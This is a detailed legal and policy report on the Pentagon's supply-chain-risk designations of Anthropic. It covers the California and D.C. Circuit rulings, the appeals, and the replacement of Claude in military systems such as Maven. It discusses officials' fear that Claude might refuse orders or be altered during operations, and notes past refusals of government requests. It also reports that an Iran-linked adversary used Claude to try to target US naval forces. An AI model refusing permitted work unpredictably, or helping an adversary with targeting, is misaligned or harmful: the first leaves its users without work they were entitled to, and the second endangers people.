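Before using Section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated that there were no alternatives, but the six identical letters he sent to committees did not discuss any.

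The obvious alternative was to follow the normal process for ending purchases of Claude, with the help Amodei had offered. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute had raised a similar objection when Anthropic sued, saying the measures went "far beyond" the least restrictive means of dealing with any security concern, according to Metz and Jenkins in *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

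The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth instead relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. That may be generous, since he had publicly called the decision final, but the law requires him to consider the alternatives before he decides.

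Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government cited a Supreme Court case that allowed an official to start with a preference, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider. The only earlier document the government offered to support the designation was a contractor's background report on Anthropic. It was dated two days after Hegseth's threat and contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

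The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had filed its technical evidence, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government said that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lawyers often drop an argument once the other side has disproved it, so this alone does not prove bad faith. But if officials had really feared that Claude would stop working during an operation, they should have checked whether this was possible before they acted.

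Lin thought Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude and Michael's "very close" email were also inconsistent with such a fear. She added that from April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence.

### What Anthropic lost, and what Lin ordered

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked the authority. This made little practical difference, because she found that the agencies had violated the First and Fifth Amendments when they carried out his order.

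The company also lost all its claims against four bodies that had taken no action, among them the Federal Reserve and the National Endowment for the Arts. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, lost on speech and due process but won on the claim that agencies had imposed penalties without legal authority, because Lin could not tell whether their actions were final.

Lin declared the government's actions unlawful and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out. She cancelled the Section 3252 designation and sent the matter back to the Pentagon, according to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a history of the San Francisco lawsuit. She also cancelled Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government had neither tried to justify nor withdrawn. Harlow had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected any mistakes.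 She refused because the problems went well beyond paperwork, and she denied the government a seven-day pause.

The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. In theory it could also try to designate the company again under Section 3252, though Mongan had told Lin that he saw no viable, lawful way to do so. Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it wanted to work productively with the government. The White House did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment.

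### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

The government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold since April. Both sides agreed to wait for the Washington case, and the government has 21 days after that case ends to tell the Ninth Circuit how it wants to proceed. The Washington court ruled on 25 September, but on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Clearinghouse still listed the Ninth Circuit appeal as open that month.

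That appeal concerns only the temporary order, which Lin's final ruling has replaced, so the government would normally have to file a new appeal to overturn her August decision. Clearinghouse's summary of 19 October does not mention one. The government usually has 60 days to appeal, in this case until late October, so it may have filed after that summary appeared.

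## The Washington appeals court sides with the Pentagon, April to December 2026

Judge Lin's rulings in California left Hegseth's Section 4713 designation in place. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard Anthropic's challenge to the designation and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The power over other contractors matters a great deal because Claude mostly reached the military inside other companies' products. The legal blog Notice & Comment called the statute "rarely used" and noted that the Pentagon had chosen it over winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

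### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court for a stay, an order suspending the designation while the judges considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also said the Pentagon was contradicting itself by forbidding its contractors to use Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

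The judges refused on 8 April, less than six weeks after the war with Iran began. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how, and from whom, the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also described it as a stay, although the judges had just denied Anthropic's request for one. The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful, but it let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude under Section 4713, even though Lin had blocked it from doing so under Section 3252.

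### The argument in May and Hegseth's decision in June

Each side had 15 minutes to argue on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas said the technology "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the two judges, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They also suggested that unpredictable software from a supplier the government did not trust might be enough of a risk.

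Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, focused instead on whether Anthropic meant Claude to fail the military. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness." She added that this was despite Michael's best efforts in his memorandum. Katsas and Rao were concerned with whether Claude might fail, and the final vote split along the same line.

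Two days later the judges asked both sides for more briefs. While the lawyers were writing them, Hegseth considered Anthropic's objections to the designation and on 3 June decided to keep it. Anthropic then filed a second petition, presumably against that decision. The court joined the two cases on 24 June and ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only brief supporting the government.

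### Why good intentions did not help Anthropic

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He began with Section 4713, which defines a supply chain risk as the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product, take data from it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it.

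Only a few of those words mattered to him. He reasoned that Anthropic is legally a person and that it shapes Claude's design and operation through training. Some of that training makes Claude refuse certain tasks, so in his reading Anthropic has manipulated the product in a way that denies users a function.

The majority held that the definition did not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion at length. The government could therefore win in Washington even if everyone at Anthropic was honest and patriotic. It did not have to make its hardest argument from California, that an American company which had openly stated its terms might become a saboteur.

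This reading makes the definition very broad. A drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports has also changed a product's design to deny a function. OpenAI has done the same if the safeguards its Pentagon contract lets it build into its models ever block an officer's request.

The statute has other limits. An agency head must determine in writing that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security" and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Those conditions would probably protect the drone maker. How well they protect an AI company in a dispute with the Pentagon depends on how closely judges review the agency head's determination.

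The majority was lenient on this point. It accepted that Hegseth had wanted "a clean break" and that he did not have to study every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor, which would have been slow and expensive. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it could have used some of that time to find out whether a translation tool, for example, needed to be removed.

### Why the majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable

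The Pentagon also needed a reason to think that Claude might fail to do what it needed, and Katsas found one in how Anthropic makes the model. The court's opinion describes how the company disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and how it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the court that these principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. Katsas also quoted Amodei's description of a training process that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

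Anthropic presumably offers such descriptions to show how careful it is, but here they helped the Pentagon. An officer can plan around a fixed list of forbidden tasks more easily than around a model that weighs principles, which might refuse something nobody thought to list, such as comparing ways into a building where children are sleeping. Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his warning about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

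Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", the argument that had worked well in California. The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The copy of Claude on a classified network may never change, but a military that wants to keep up with its rivals will have to replace it, and Anthropic decides how to train the replacement.

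This is the strongest part of the opinion, though it proves less than it seems to. The Pentagon tests each new version, which gives it a chance to find unwelcome refusals, even if no test can cover every order an officer might give. The clause Hegseth demanded also would not have removed any refusals from Claude. If the danger lay in the training, it is odd that a signature on 27 February would have satisfied him. A defender of the ruling could reply that a company that has promised to allow every lawful use has less reason to train its model to refuse one, and that the Pentagon could hold it to the promise.

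### The question about an overseas operation

Katsas discussed the executive's question to Palantir near the start of his opinion. He wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an operation abroad, "leaving the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". He cited this and the past refusals as evidence that the risk was more than theoretical. Michael had written that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working.

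"Dispute" seems too strong a word, since on the public evidence neither Michael nor Amodei was arguing that the prohibitions applied.

Lin had looked at the same episode and found nothing to show what had worried the executive. Katsas did not need to know, because he read the statute to mean it was enough that the question had left officials unsure of their supplier. That is a reasonable way for a military planner to think, but it is hard on suppliers as a legal standard, since a misunderstanding can make an official unsure.

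Anthropic suggested that this was what had happened, as the majority acknowledged. According to Bot Mutiny, the press reports on Maduro's capture that Anthropic put into the record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Anthropic has denied that account since February. Its lawyers probably filed the reports to show what officials were telling reporters, without vouching for everything in them, as lawyers often do with news coverage.

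The judges made no finding on whether the reports were true. The majority's reasoning did not depend on the link to Maduro, since any sensitive operation would have supported the same reasoning.

### Notice and speech

Hegseth had given Anthropic no warning, relying on an exception in Section 4713 for "an urgent national security interest". Anthropic argued that there was no such urgency.

The majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply on 3 June. Because Anthropic had already made its case and lost, the judges thought it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. They also dismissed the due process claim, reasoning that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's objections after the exclusion instead of before it.

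The argument about harmlessness is less convincing than the rest of the opinion. The official who rejected Anthropic's objections in June had already announced his decision publicly in February and called it final. Congress presumably required the warning to come before the decision because people find it hard to retreat from a position they have taken in public. The requirement has little force if an agency can make up for a missing hearing by rejecting the supplier's objections later.

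On free speech, Katsas accepted, as Lin had, that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had taken serious action against the company. But he saw "no causal connection" between the two.

His reason was the order of events, which he laid out in a long passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon did nothing against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it a contract in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only once Anthropic had refused the clause. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether the government has acted lawfully. He pointed out that most of the post was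 about the company's refusal to allow every lawful use, and concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Hegseth was not punishing Amodei for his general views on AI, because officials had tolerated those views for years. It is weaker evidence of what changed in the last month before the break, when newspapers began reporting the quarrel. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation, and the timeline leaves that out.

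### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". It appears in the statute alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe the acts of someone deceiving a customer. She concluded that "manipulate" likewise covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

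On Henderson's reading, Congress was worried about secret interference, and the Pentagon can deal with unwelcome contract terms as any buyer does. If a supplier's contract bars customers from using its model to choose targets, the Pentagon can plan around the restriction or buy something else. It can do neither about a model secretly trained to give wrong coordinates until the damage is done.

The word "maliciously" helps both sides. Congress attached it to only one item in the list, which suggests that it knew how to require a bad motive and chose not to elsewhere. That favours Katsas. But if "manipulate" already covers changes made in good faith, "maliciously" has almost no purpose, because adding an unwanted function without malice would count as manipulation anyway. Judges generally try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words pointless, which favours Henderson. Her reading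 seems slightly better, though the question is closer than Anthropic's supporters tend to admit.

She also worried about whichever company replaced Anthropic. It would have to choose, she wrote: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Pentagon could already refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it disliked. On the majority's reading, it can also threaten that supplier's business with every other defence contractor, which strengthens its negotiating position considerably.

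Henderson's approach leaves the Pentagon with a problem, because a model that refuses an order during a battle is dangerous even if its maker has been open. She was addressing what this statute allows, so she did not have to say how the military should protect itself.

She did not reach the free speech claim because she thought the statute did not authorise Hegseth's action. She wrote that Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that it "did fall within" the definition, but the summary is probably missing the word "not".

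### How two courts came to disagree

Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March, and both relied on the Michael memo. The statutes' different wording explains much of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. "Any person" plainly includes Anthropic, but "adversary" is harder to apply to it. The Washington majority accordingly said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

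The two cases involved different statutes, but the same First Amendment applied in both, and the courts asked much the same question about what had caused the government to act. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, while Katsas found that it played no part. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the government acted.

One of the two courts is probably wrong about Hegseth's motive. Lin's finding of retaliation covered the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the Section 4713 designation and for the same stated reasons. He can hardly have signed one to punish Anthropic for its speech and the other purely because of a contract. The rulings would be easier to reconcile if Lin had judged only the wider measures, which were Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.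 A disagreement over a contract clause explains why the Pentagon would want to stop using Claude itself, but it does not explain those measures very well.

The courts also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", while the Washington majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Lin accepted that judges owe the military some deference, but she wanted evidence that Anthropic might do what officials said they feared. Katsas and Rao treated the uncertainty itself as the danger, and thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Their approach makes most sense when officials have studied a risk that judges are poorly placed to understand, and less sense here because Michael wrote his assessment three days after Hegseth announced the result.

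In practice the Washington ruling matters more to the military, because it lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts and its contractors' work for it, whatever happens in California. Lin's ruling mainly protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with defence contractors when they are not working for the Pentagon.

### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic told Reuters that it respectfully disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation shortly before it plans to sell shares to the public.

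The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that had joined a brief for Anthropic, called the decision "troubling" on 2 October. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Full-court rehearings are rare and require a majority vote of the court's active judges. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the case raised "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicted with decisions of the Supreme Court and of the D.C. Circuit itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), they wrote that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked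 power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. They also brought up again the hearing that Hegseth had skipped. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarised their warning that American companies now risked punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The petition also relied on the conflict with Lin's ruling. This is one of its weaker points, because an appeals court does not have to follow a trial judge in another part of the country, and Lin was applying a different statute.

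Two days later Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thinks Congress's own words suggest the law was meant to address other threats. Frazier grants that the hearings, reports and speeches behind a law cannot decide a case by themselves. Judges who care mainly about the text will give them little weight, but other judges might consult them because both readings of "manipulate" are plausible.

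Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, urged the full court to take the case. So did a group of former national security officials and the Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. These arguments have little to do with the meaning of "manipulate", but they may help persuade judges that the case is important enough to rehear.

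On 20 November, Morse (2026) published the most optimistic forecast for Anthropic, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. He thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases in eight years is a short record, and it doesn't show how often the court left similar rulings alone. Still, Anthropic has better odds than most losing parties because the panel was divided, the dissenter is a Republican appointee, and Democratic presidents appointed most of the judges who would vote.

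The petition was still pending when Morse wrote. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the September ruling, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to step in.

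## Claude in military use after the ban, March to December 2026

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after Hegseth announced the blacklisting, and was at war with Iran for part of that time. Trump had given the military six months to phase Claude out. On 5 March Amodei said his priority was to make sure troops were not "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

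Anthropic had to do little to keep Claude in service. The copies already on classified networks would keep working for as long as the Pentagon and its contractors ran them. Anthropic could have withheld new versions and technical help, but Amodei was presumably promising to keep providing them.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The evidence that the military used Claude in Iran is better than the evidence for Caracas, because it comes partly from a named official. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in American operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrases him, so the words about Iran may be the reporter's. But Stanley was explaining how the department would replace those products,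 and the time he said it needed suggests that they were in use.

The military itself was vaguer, confirming that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, according to Fox News. That phrase could describe Claude, but it could equally describe software that finds vehicles in satellite photographs, or Grok, which the Pentagon had approved for classified work just before the war. The statement therefore does not confirm that the military used Claude, although some news stories presented it as confirmation.

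Much of the reporting concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing military intelligence. It grew out of Project Maven and combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports. Officers use it to follow events and prepare strikes. Claude, one of its components, sorted and analysed information, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site that summarised a BBC report.

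So saying that Maven did something doesn't mean that Claude did it. This distinction matters in the worst case of the war, an American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the bombing. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to the same article, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site as a target.

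The underlying mistake seems to have been in the records. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military had not properly updated its intelligence file. If the file still listed the building as military, ordinary database software could have put it on a target list without a language model. Claude might also have summarised the outdated file and repeated the error, or had the chance to notice a conflict with newer information and missed it. No published source establishes which of these happened, if any.

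The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Petraeus is probably right, but his statement does not establish how much that person knew. Amodei had said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejects the idea that AI picks targets. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told CBS on 11 October that targeting is a process. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it in four hours with AI.

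Sankar meant this as a defence, but critics can also use his figures. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, and nobody can check in that time whether a former barracks is now a school. Other officers may examine each target before or after the planner does, and Sankar, who was selling the product, may have chosen a flattering example. But if the figures are roughly right, faster planning does little for accuracy unless somebody spends part of the saved time checking targets.

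In September Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had also used Claude in the war, to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). Anthropic could presumably detect this because it operates the public service itself. It therefore knew more about this use of Claude than about the Pentagon's.

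### What replacing the model involved

Replacing the model inside a system like Maven is harder than it looks from the outside. The new model has to connect to the system the same way the old one did, and much else depends on how it behaves.

The military first needs a version of the new model that can run on a classified network. A cloud provider has to host it there, and the provider and the Pentagon have to test it as they did Claude. A competitor that had sold mainly to civilians would also have to make its model refuse less often, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Otherwise, the model might refuse to work with a report about casualties.

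Then someone has to find every place where the old model is in use. This is easy when analysts open Claude directly, but harder when a contractor's program sends text to Claude in the background and shows the officer only the result.

Each of these programs gives the model written instructions and needs the answer in a certain form. Engineers wrote and adjusted those instructions while watching how Claude responded. Suppose one program has the model list every vehicle mentioned in a batch of reports, with a time and a grid reference, and then plots the results on a map. Another model might put the grid reference in a different format, which would cause an error on the map that somebody will notice. It might instead leave out vehicles that the reports describe as "possible", and they would be missing from the map with no error to reveal the omission.

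For this reason the engineers have to run the new model on old cases and compare its answers with the old model's. They also have to check for new refusals, since a model that writes better summaries may decline a request that Claude accepted. Finally, the users have to learn how the new model behaves. An analyst who has worked with one model for a year knows roughly when to distrust it, but that knowledge does not carry over to another.

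Palantir's design makes part of switching models easier. Sankar said that people who build applications on its software choose which models to use, and that customers' ability to switch has driven the company's commercial growth. Connecting a new model may therefore take minutes, but the design doesn't shorten the testing, and a military at war has an obvious reason to leave a working system alone.

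### A deadline missed by about five weeks

The Pentagon's March removal order set a deadline of 1 September. Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that by early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The six-month phase-out was then half over, which helps explain why the work ran late.

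The courts did not delay the Pentagon's move away from Claude. Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this point as central. The appeals court in Washington never suspended the other designation.

On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Emil Michael told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month. He did not explain what the 90% measured. Counting systems, users or requests might give very different figures.

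The Pentagon told the BBC in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven a week earlier, which conflicts with Michael's account. iNews24 reported that the delay arose because Claude was built into so many systems.

Both accounts could be partly true. Many commands use Maven, and Palantir may have moved the main functions in the spring or summer while some smaller applications kept using Claude. Claude may also have remained installed as an option that few people selected. If neither explanation is right, the BBC's sources are probably closer to the truth about Maven. Michael had led the campaign against Anthropic and had a strong motive to make the separation look quick and painless, while the sources described something specific and recent. But they were anonymous, and their motives are unknown.

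The outcome is less in doubt. Six days after the BBC's report, Sankar said of Anthropic's technology, "It's already been replaced," and added that the change had not affected operations. Palantir was well placed to know, but it also earns money by persuading customers that they can change models without trouble. His claim about the effect on operations therefore deserves more caution than his claim that the technology had been replaced.

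Michael went further and said the change had "been great". According to him, military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. These impressions are second-hand, and the comparison may have been unfair. The Pentagon had decided in March to get rid of Claude and had little reason to install newer versions, so users may have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with a Claude model from the winter.

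An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent at the same conference was less positive. The official said they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which at that point did not let the official build agents or connect the models to an inbox, so the official might have been just as productive at home with ChatGPT.

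### The new suppliers and their terms

Sankar said the replacements were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael had wanted several suppliers since before the blacklisting, and in September he called the reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He gave the example of a model falling behind its competitors. That risk is more ordinary than sabotage, and it would have justified the same policy change without a designation.

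OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's main demand by the end of February. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that they had agreed to the use of their tools in any "lawful" scenario. Only Anthropic and xAI had approval for classified settings at that point, so Google may have later taken on classified work under different terms from those it accepted in February.

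OpenAI came closest to keeping something like the two restrictions, through the built-in safeguards and cloud-only supply in its February agreement, which may stop some of the uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited. If an officer asked an OpenAI model to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased location data, for example, a safeguard might block the request. If it didn't, and the law allowed the profiles, the lawful-use clause would give OpenAI no grounds to object, whereas Anthropic's contract would have prohibited the work whether or not the model complied.

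For xAI, the February reporting describes a plain acceptance of lawful use, without conditions resembling the two restrictions.

Nvidia's Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means that Nvidia publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. The Pentagon could keep a copy on its own computers and remove refusals it disliked without asking Nvidia. That would largely address Michael's fear of depending on how a supplier trains its model. It would also leave nobody outside the government able to enforce limits on the model's use, except through any conditions in the licence.

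Michael replied that existing law and Pentagon rules already prohibited both uses, Michigan Public reported in February. He told CBS News that people had to trust the military "to do the right thing". But the Pentagon can change its own rules, and the law permits much of the surveillance that worried Amodei.

### The government's other dealings with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were discussing new business with Anthropic. The company held talks at the White House in April, less than two months after Trump had ordered every agency to stop using its technology. From that month, officials were also considering how agencies could use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, which the company was offering for cyber defence.

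This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum. Searching government software for security holes reveals exactly where the government is vulnerable. If officials had believed that Anthropic might plant a backdoor or sabotage its customers, this was one of the last jobs they should have given its model. Judge Lin reached much the same conclusion.

The interest in Mythos is easier to reconcile with the argument that won in Washington, that Claude might refuse an order in battle. A refusal during a search for software bugs is only a nuisance, because someone can run the search again with another model. A government could reasonably want Anthropic's technology for finding bugs and not for combat. But it can act on that distinction by choosing what to buy, without declaring the seller a security risk.

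On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation, Anthropic joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic and five other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

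The accord suggests that the White House had stopped shunning Anthropic, but it did not end the military ban. About a week later, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Trump's February order had been meant to cut the company off from the whole government, but by autumn the government's hostility was largely confined to the Pentagon, where it had started.

### Gains and losses

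The Pentagon got most of what it had asked for. Several suppliers now serve its classified networks on terms that allow any lawful use, and an appellate ruling lets it exclude a company whose training choices it distrusts. But it spent seven months, some of them at war, replacing a model that its own people had praised, and it lost the California case.

Anthropic kept the two restrictions and lost its military business. The direct loss was modest, since even at its maximum value the Pentagon agreement would have brought in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue.

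The damage among other customers was potentially much larger. Some military contractors dropped Claude within days of Hegseth's post. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said companies with large defence contracts interpret the rules very strictly.

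Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It had reason to choose a high figure, because proof of serious harm would help its case for court relief, and some of that business may return. Even a tenth of that amount would be more than Anthropic lost with the contract.

Palantir's CTO, Sankar, told Stratechery, a technology newsletter, that he did not regret working with Anthropic and that the two companies still work together, as Constantin (2026) reported on 1 November in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*. That fits Anthropic's narrow reading of the designation, under which it would affect only Palantir's work for the Pentagon.

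Anthropic and the Pentagon had evidently not settled by 20 November, when Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still before the Washington court.
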